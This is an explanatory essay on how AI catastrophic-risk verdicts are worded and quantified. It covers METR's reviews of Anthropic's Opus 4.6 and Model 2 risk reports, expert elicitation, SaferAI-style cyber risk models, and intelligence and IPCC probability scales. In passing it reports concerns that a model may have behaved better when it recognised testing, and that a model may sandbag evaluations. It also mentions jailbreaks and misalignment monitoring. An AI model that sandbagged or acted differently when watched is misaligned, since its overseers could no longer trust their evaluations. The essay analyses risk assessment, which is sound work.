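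The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the other five directly to clarify their initial answers. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

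METR considered the answer options a significant flaw. All 16 people chose the lowest one, which covered any chance from 0% to 49%, so the result would have been the same whether they all thought the chance was 1% or 45%. The risk of catastrophe would be smaller than the chance of the model replacing a researcher, since more would have to go wrong. But Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model lacked the ability, and "under 50%" is weak evidence of that.

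METR called the follow-up a minor issue. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic also wrote only to people whose answers implied a higher risk, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. One of the five never answered the question directly. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that fifteen of the sixteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

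The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff first read that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out" the threshold, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more participants, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and what access they had. Percentages would make the answers more precise, but not necessarily more accurate. METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and the results gave reason to doubt that people are well calibrated about AI's effect on their own work.

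METR, the reviewer, described the "<1%" option as closer to representing "very low". This is the nearest the exchange came to giving the phrase a numeric meaning, but the description was not Anthropic's, and the percentage referred to the chance of replacing a researcher, not the chance of a catastrophe.

### How METR could agree with a rating and reject its support

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the model's record since release. The public had used the model for months, with no credible reports that it had automated any important field of research.

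This position is consistent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A table in METR's May review rates the rigour of Anthropic's analysis in one column and shows whether METR agrees with the claim in another. For the claim that the risk was very low, METR entered "Significant issue(s)" and "Agree". METR was "Uncertain" about an intermediate step, in which Anthropic inferred a low risk from the model's inability to automate research fully. METR objected that a model could speed up research dangerously while people still chose the direction of the research.

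In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) likewise agreed with the verdict of "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it and behaved better as a result. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

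A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have a public record of this kind, and none exists for a model that stays inside the company, such as Model 2 in the August report. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August misalignment rating for METR, their best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

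The most useful part of METR's review is its reason for agreeing with "low", which an official who hears only the verdict would miss. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much damage, the verdict becomes less reassuring with each more capable model. Reassurance based on working safeguards might last longer.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible than check the companies' conclusions. Readers could then form their own view of the risk, whichever word the company had chosen.

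### Press coverage of one word

The August change was easy to report, and journalists interpreted it in several ways. Axios wrote in its headline that Anthropic saw "AI risks rising", but added in the article that the company still considered the most serious risks low. The headline is defensible because greater uncertainty can raise a probability, but readers would be unlikely to guess from it that Anthropic thought its evidence could still support the old rating.

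SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reported the February rating as a "very low" chance that the models would cause such situations. Under the August definition, the rating covers how severe the harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a 1% chance of a full catastrophe and a 10% chance of something a tenth as bad would count as the same risk. The article also described the category as "smaller hazards", but Anthropic had written in February that sabotage could have nearly as big an impact as the worst catastrophes it considers. Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the "smaller hazards" description.

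Another error appeared in a database of AI incidents that the OECD runs for policymakers. Its AI-generated entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), gives increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason Anthropic would not release Model 2. But Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

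Attention to the rating may also have distracted readers from the rest of the 186-page report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious finding was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. The filters, which are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic's February report, issued during that period, listed the filters among its safeguards and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

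## How a numeric probability of AI harm is produced

Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk uses words instead of the numbers needed for a calculation. Researchers get numbers in two main ways. They can ask experts directly for the probability of a harm, such as a human-caused epidemic, or they can build a risk model, which breaks the harm into steps, assigns a number to each and combines them. The numbers for the steps also come largely from experts, because there is little data on harm from AI.

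Both routes therefore depend on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. A common version is the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, see or discuss the group's answers, and then answer again. Answering alone first keeps a confident colleague from influencing the others' initial estimates. The discussion lets experts share relevant facts before they give their final answers.

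### Asking for the probability directly

The best-known example for biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

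The institute then asked how this figure would change if AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

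Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passes the test, can't consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of passing (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%). If she then learns that AI has passed, her earlier answers imply a risk of about 1.5%. The group's revised forecast could still differ from 1.5%, because the group's 0.3% and 1.5% are medians that may come from different people, and because an expert might decide that a test AI passed so early means less than she had assumed.

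The experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This comparison may be more reliable than either figure, since an expert who is too pessimistic will overestimate both.

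In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results of the 153-person laboratory trial came out. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices without AI, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. This group overestimated how much AI would help with lab work, whereas the 2025 participants had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test. If passing the test doesn't reliably predict practical help, the 1.5% estimate may be too high.

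The later group's median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidents included, fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial results. When they were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The range narrowed after they saw the trial results and one another's answers, possibly because they had learned something or because they had moved towards the group.

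When experts' estimates vary widely, the reported probability depends on the choice of average. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated this risk. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a report could truthfully give either figure as the experts' average.

The probability also depends on the exact question asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and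 June 2026, the median expert put a 62% chance on a single AI-driven event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance by then. The gap between 85% and 15% arises partly because the 18 risks aren't independent and the Delphi study included slow harms such as unemployment, while the other survey asked about a single event. Even so, an official's impression of the danger could depend heavily on which survey she read.

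### Building the probability from steps

Suppose twenty groups want to carry out a certain attack. Each has a 5% chance of attempting it in a given year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. If AI raises the chance of success to 5%, the expected number rises by 0.03 to 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. When the expected number is this small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one success.

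Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a fuller version of this calculation. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The modellers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which can give hundreds of combinations, and kept nine. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that have been common and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
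2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The modellers split the chance of success further, into stages such as getting into a network and moving through it.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident data, case studies and a review by a security expert.
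4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help. The modellers used two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks): Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation, which produces a range of possible yearly damage instead of a single figure.

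The fifth step turns a test score into a probability. No data show how a benchmark score relates to a criminal's success rate, so experts have to estimate the relationship. They suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They might then estimate the chance that a crime group with full access to that model could write a certain kind of malware. Repeating the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve. For the twenty groups, experts might put the chance of success at 2% without AI, 3% if the AI can solve an easy task, 5% for a harder one and 8% for the hardest. When a developer releases a new AI model, the modellers can test it and read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

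The modellers also checked the third step by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities that one security expert was due to review, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he was reading critically, but the check tested only one reviewer.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, in which a moderately capable group locks a small company's data and demands a ransom. Each expert gave fifty sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by superforecasters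 and estimated everything again. An expert can spend up to a month working part-time on one risk model.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because the expert overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

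For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used five simulated experts, each a security professional with a detailed background, played by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

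A gap that large can arise because the figures are multiplied together. If the simulated figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower than the human ones, their product would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human product.

According to the simulated experts, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in phishing. The phishing result rests on especially indirect evidence, because neither benchmark directly tests the ability to deceive people. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but the modellers suspect that part of the fall came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty.

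The modellers calculate the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, so the mean can change even when the most likely figure doesn't. Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $30 million. The mean is $6.5 million. A simulated expert who considers the same attack with AI might also give $2 million as the most likely figure, but a range of only $1 million to $3 million. The mean is then $2 million, so AI seems to have cut the damage by more than two-thirds.

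Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their "state of the art" is also more than a year old, and OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. They separately estimated the risk from an AI model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks, and the total was much higher. Those estimates are probably closer to the situation in late 2026.

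It has become more common to use AI models as simulated experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. Their median forecast was a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts gave a 2% chance when asked a similar question a few months earlier.

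*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But it lists conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow if something else happened, among the remaining challenges. The question about benchmark tasks requires a conditional forecast.

Simulated experts may also agree with one another too much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compares the AI researchers' answers with those of AI models. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 23 percentage points among the researchers and 4.6 among the models. Agreement among five simulated experts may therefore be closer to a single opinion than to five independent ones.

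### Multiplying uncertain numbers

The example of the twenty groups used a single number for each of its three factors. Suppose instead that each number could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, they will often partly offset each other. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and three independent errors of equal size add up to √3 times one of them, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. If the errors are always too high together or too low together, the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

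| Errors | Low end, successes a year | Best estimate | High end, successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Moving together | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

In the second row, the true figure could be one success in more than a thousand years or one every two years. Both rows have the same best estimate, so an official who hears only "2% a year" can't tell which row applies.

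Murray and colleagues combine the experts' estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time matters because an expert who estimates a high number of attackers may also estimate high damage, and mixing answers from different experts would hide that pattern.

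In the ransomware scenario, the mean damage based on the human experts' answers was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few very bad outcomes pulled it up. "Expected damage" is therefore higher than what the experts would expect in a typical case. The modellers think they probably still underestimate such extremes, and would prefer to model them separately.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

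A risk model covers only the scenarios its makers thought of. Modellers can add a "leak" term to allow for routes they have missed, but Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity. They also favoured types of attack that had happened before, so they could easily miss a new kind that only AI makes possible. If the twenty groups had a second, overlooked route that added 0.03 successes a year, the true total would be 0.05, and more careful work on the original three factors would never reveal it. Direct elicitation has an advantage here, because an expert estimating the overall probability can allow for routes she can't name. On the other hand, the cyber models assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve, which pushes the estimates up.

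Treating dependent steps as independent causes a different error. If an attack has three independent stages, and attackers have a 30% chance of completing each one, 2.7% of attacks succeed (0.3³). But if half of the attackers are skilled and have a 55% chance at each stage, while the others have a 5% chance, about 8.3% of attacks succeed. The average chance at each stage is still 30%, but the same skilled people tend to get through all three.

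The modellers reduce this problem by asking for the chance that each stage succeeds given that the previous one did. But they don't model every link between factors. For example, a better chance of success might attract more attackers. If AI raised the twenty groups' chance of success from 2% to 5%, and this raised each group's chance of attempting an attack from 5% to 10%, the expected number of successes would be 0.1, rather than the 0.05 expected if the chance of an attempt stayed at 5%.

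Nine experts who have read the same incident reports may all make the same mistake, and averaging their answers won't remove it. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, averaging nine answers reduces error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5)).

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when their experts share sources. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti estimated how the risk would change if AI helped another 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan attacks. He concluded that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is similar to the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the 2025 survey, although the survey asked about a broader set of epidemics and a different AI capability. The similarity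 is some evidence for both estimates, but the two groups of experts had some sources in common.

The most serious error may be a test that understates what the AI model can do, either because the test is poor or because the model is sandbagging. Many of the factors are estimated from the same test score, so those estimates would all be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an error would outweigh every other input if they added it to their models.

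The example of the twenty groups supports them. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the tests understate what the AI model can do and that all three factors are really three times as high. The expected number of successes is then 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.54, or about 0.1 a year. That is nearly five times the original estimate, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the tests were wrong.

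### The modellers' reply

Murray and colleagues concede many of these weaknesses, and their list of limitations runs to several pages. They argue that specific numbers are still worth publishing because they let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two advisers who rate a risk "low" and "moderate" may argue for a long time without noticing that they agree about everything except how many groups would attempt an attack. If one writes down 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 and the other writes down 200 × 0.05 × 0.02, they can see this immediately.

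In the ransomware study, the human and simulated experts largely agreed on how likely each stage of an attack was to succeed, but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers and their victims' losses. Better data on these quantities would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than another test of whether AI can write malware.

Critics can also check numeric forecasts against what happens. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures hardly change, the modellers have to look for the error, whereas they could defend a forecast of a "significant" rise after almost any result. Direct elicitation can produce checkable forecasts too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared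 with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

This reply supports breaking the risk into factors more than it supports the total probability. Experts can correct a factor that they can see, but if nobody included a scenario, there is no estimate for them to correct. Policymakers can already use these risk models to decide what to investigate next. Comparing the models' totals with an acceptance limit, as nuclear regulators do with reactor risks, would require much better evidence for the link between test scores and harm.

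## Standard probability vocabularies in intelligence and climate reports

A standard vocabulary is an official list that ties each probability word to a numeric range. Assessors can use one when they find percentages too precise and words like "low" too vague. American and British intelligence agencies have such lists, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The American effort began with a misunderstanding in 1951.

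### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report for senior officials, that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that supervised the drafting, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

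Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all approved the same sentence without noticing that they disagreed about its meaning. This troubled Kent more than the official's misreading, because the board had already issued 28 estimates and might never have really agreed on any of them.

A similar phrase caused trouble ten years later. Early in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of success. According to Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion, David Gray, the general in charge of the review, had meant about 30%. The Chiefs' paper left out the number, and "fair chance" sounded encouraging. President Kennedy approved a landing at the Bay of Pigs that April, and Castro's forces defeated it within three days.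 The phrase was at most one cause of the failure, since the Chiefs had reviewed an earlier plan with a different landing site.

### Kent's table and the "poets"

After the Yugoslavia estimate, Kent and a colleague on the board, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give such words fixed meanings. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that intelligence evidence rarely justifies such fine distinctions. On their second attempt they started from the numbers and settled on five categories:

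| Phrase | Chance of the event | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The table has gaps, and no phrase covers a 15% chance, for example. Kent reserved "possible" for events that analysts could neither rule out nor give odds for, and he insisted that they never add a modifier to it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because the modifier implied odds without specifying them.

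Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. One of them thought he was giving language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which let a writer suggest odds when the evidence is too thin for "probably". Kent considered this fudging. Their best argument was that many readers would ignore the definitions, so an analyst who agonised over the exact word might convey no more than one who gave a general impression. Kent admitted this was true, and deplored it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion to Kent's article, reported a survey that partly supports both sides. The survey found general agreement on what "probable" meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

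Kent gave up on printing his table in every estimate, and the CIA's introduction to a later reprint of his article acknowledges that his efforts to quantify did not prevail. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but the rules for American analysts still rely on words. Those rules grew out of the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence University recounts that Congress then required reviews of whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly.

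### Three current scales

The American scale is part of Directive 203, ODNI's 2015 directive on analytic standards. Later amendments did not change the ranges, and FAS's list of published directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no successor. The British scale, called the probability yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

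The IPCC scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The panel kept the scale for its sixth assessment, as shown in a table in the R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021).

| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
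| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
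| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same word can mean different things on different scales, and the same probability can get different words. In the invented example, the assessors saw a 40% chance that the next model would cross the threshold. An American analyst would call that "unlikely", a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". An official who reads all three kinds of report could easily mistake the different wording for disagreement.

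The UK yardstick has six gaps of about five percentage points each, so 30% of the scale has no term. An analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round it down to "highly unlikely" or up to "unlikely". The gaps probably prevent some arguments about borderline cases. On the US scale, neighbouring ranges share a boundary, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes debates among analysts over these two terms. Its author finds the scale restrictive and cumbersome, much as Kent's poets did, and believes analysts seldom consult it.

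Ranges on the IPCC scale overlap because most of them are open-ended. "Likely" means at least 66%, so it includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain". Calling a 99% chance "likely" is therefore true but uninformative. Similarly, "unlikely" means only that the chance is no higher than about 33%. The definitions don't guarantee that authors chose the strongest term they could, although a reader might reasonably assume so. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, when authors have enough information to give one. The British guidance favours words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and numbers would make them look too precise.

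### Likelihood and confidence

All three systems separate how likely an event is from how good the evidence is. US analysts must put the two in different sentences. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their sources, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how they could become more confident. Changeability matters for AI because good evidence about one model may be of little use in assessing the next.

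The IPCC gives a likelihood for a finding only if its confidence in the finding is high or very high, and it then need not state the confidence. It derives the level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", from the strength of the evidence ("limited", "medium" or "robust") and how far the evidence agrees ("low", "medium" or "high"). If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports only those two ratings. Its reports may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that the answer is unknown.

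Suppose two teams both estimate a 15% chance that a model is over a threshold, the first after three months of full access and the second after a week of using it through a chat window. British analysts would write "highly unlikely" in both cases, perhaps with high confidence for the first team and low confidence for the second. Under the IPCC's rules, the first team could report 15% or "unlikely", while the second would probably report "limited evidence" and no probability.

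The IPCC's rule prevents a weak guess from looking like a finding. But officials still have to decide how to respond to poorly understood dangers, and might prefer a rough estimate of 15% to no estimate. The rule is also hard to follow. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

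### A British assessment of AI and cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the yardstick to AI in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The report directs readers to the scale under the heading "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?" Kent would not have allowed the phrase "realistic possibility", but readers can look up its meaning. Four of the report's judgements show how well this works.

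The NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to research their targets, find weaknesses in software and write basic malware. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a chance of at least about 95%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) later supported this judgement, finding that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using AI in their operations.

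Another "almost certain" judgement was that AI would further shorten the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which had already shrunk to days. Analysts can measure that interval, so this is one of the easier forecasts to check, but showing that AI caused the change is difficult. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that attackers were exploiting flaws faster, and conclude that AI appears to have contributed but was probably less important than other factors.

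The NCSC also considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", or about 25–35%. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues, who covered evidence up to December 2025, knew of no end-to-end attack in the real world. In 2026, however, Anthropic's models hacked real websites during an evaluation. It is unclear whether this counts, because the NCSC did not define "advanced" and an accident during testing may not be an attack. "To 2027" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the start or the end of the year. Even a clear case would not show that the forecast was bad, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

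The NCSC's fourth judgement was that there was a "realistic possibility", or 40% to just under 50%, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or stayed the same. Nobody can check this forecast if defences improve, and even if they don't, someone has to decide which systems are critical and how to measure their vulnerability.

In each case the yardstick makes the probability fairly clear, but the event remains vague. Five of the six key judgements contain "almost certainly", which is easier to justify when almost any change would count. For example, the NCSC predicted an increase in the "frequency and intensity" of cyber threats. A 1% rise and a tenfold rise would both fit this prediction, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

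In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, a period that has now ended. Several types of attack became more common, but Bengio and colleagues note that the increases could also reflect better detection, and that AI's exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown. The forecast was probably right, but nobody can demonstrate this from the number of attacks.

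The published 2025 assessment also has no confidence ratings, although PHIA, the office responsible for the yardstick, calls in its common standards for a way to make the quality of the evidence explicit. The assessment's closest equivalent is a general warning that AI is changing fast and "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55–75% chance, but readers can't tell which judgements a surprise would overturn.

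Still, readers can check some of the reasoning when probability words have defined ranges. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and inferred that there would "almost certainly" be a digital divide. These terms are consistent, because if the chance of universal access is at most 5%, the chance that someone lacks it is at least 95%. But the NCSC also expected a "large proportion" of systems to be more vulnerable, which doesn't follow from the lack of universal access. Readers can't do this kind of arithmetic with Anthropic's "low" and "very low", because those terms have no defined ranges.

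### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The opening pages describe the report's scope and review process but contain no scale of probability words.

AI risk assessments often describe outcomes as "plausible" instead of using a standard probability scale. One assessment describes four plausible scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows down, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. It reports "little expert consensus" about which is most likely. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" in a similar way, for important outcomes that they can't rule out or put odds on. Calling all four scenarios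 plausible gives governments a reason to plan for them all, but doesn't help them decide how much to spend on each.

The paper attaches a likelihood to some of its judgements. It rates AI "very likely" to have contributed to the increase in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. It gives reasons for both ratings. The stronger one rests on AI's clear ability to produce phishing messages and deepfakes as well as on reports of attackers using it. But "very likely" means 80–95% to a US intelligence analyst and 90–100% to a climate scientist, and the paper doesn't specify which range applies.

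AI risk assessments usually describe disagreement among experts in words too. For example, they report that experts' views vary widely on the likelihood of loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That description would fit estimates ranging from 1% to 10%, or from one in a million to 50%.

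The report's most informative account of a disagreement comes from a pilot study it cites, which asked forecasters how likely AI was to make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. A standard vocabulary would have made the report worse here, because an American intelligence analyst could call both figures "very unlikely", which would hide the disagreement.

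Choosing one probability word for the whole group would also be difficult. If experts disagree as much as the authors suggest, a collective "unlikely" might not represent anyone's view. The IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement would suit such questions better. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would be an honest verdict on loss of control, and readers could compare it with the verdicts on other risks. The authors could then add the range of individual estimates, which group figures such as the 20% and the 8% don't show.

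### Everything below 5%

For catastrophic risks, these vocabularies are weakest at the bottom of the scale. In the British vocabulary, "remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5%, which includes both one in twenty and one in a million. For an epidemic that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 50,000 at the first probability and one at the second.

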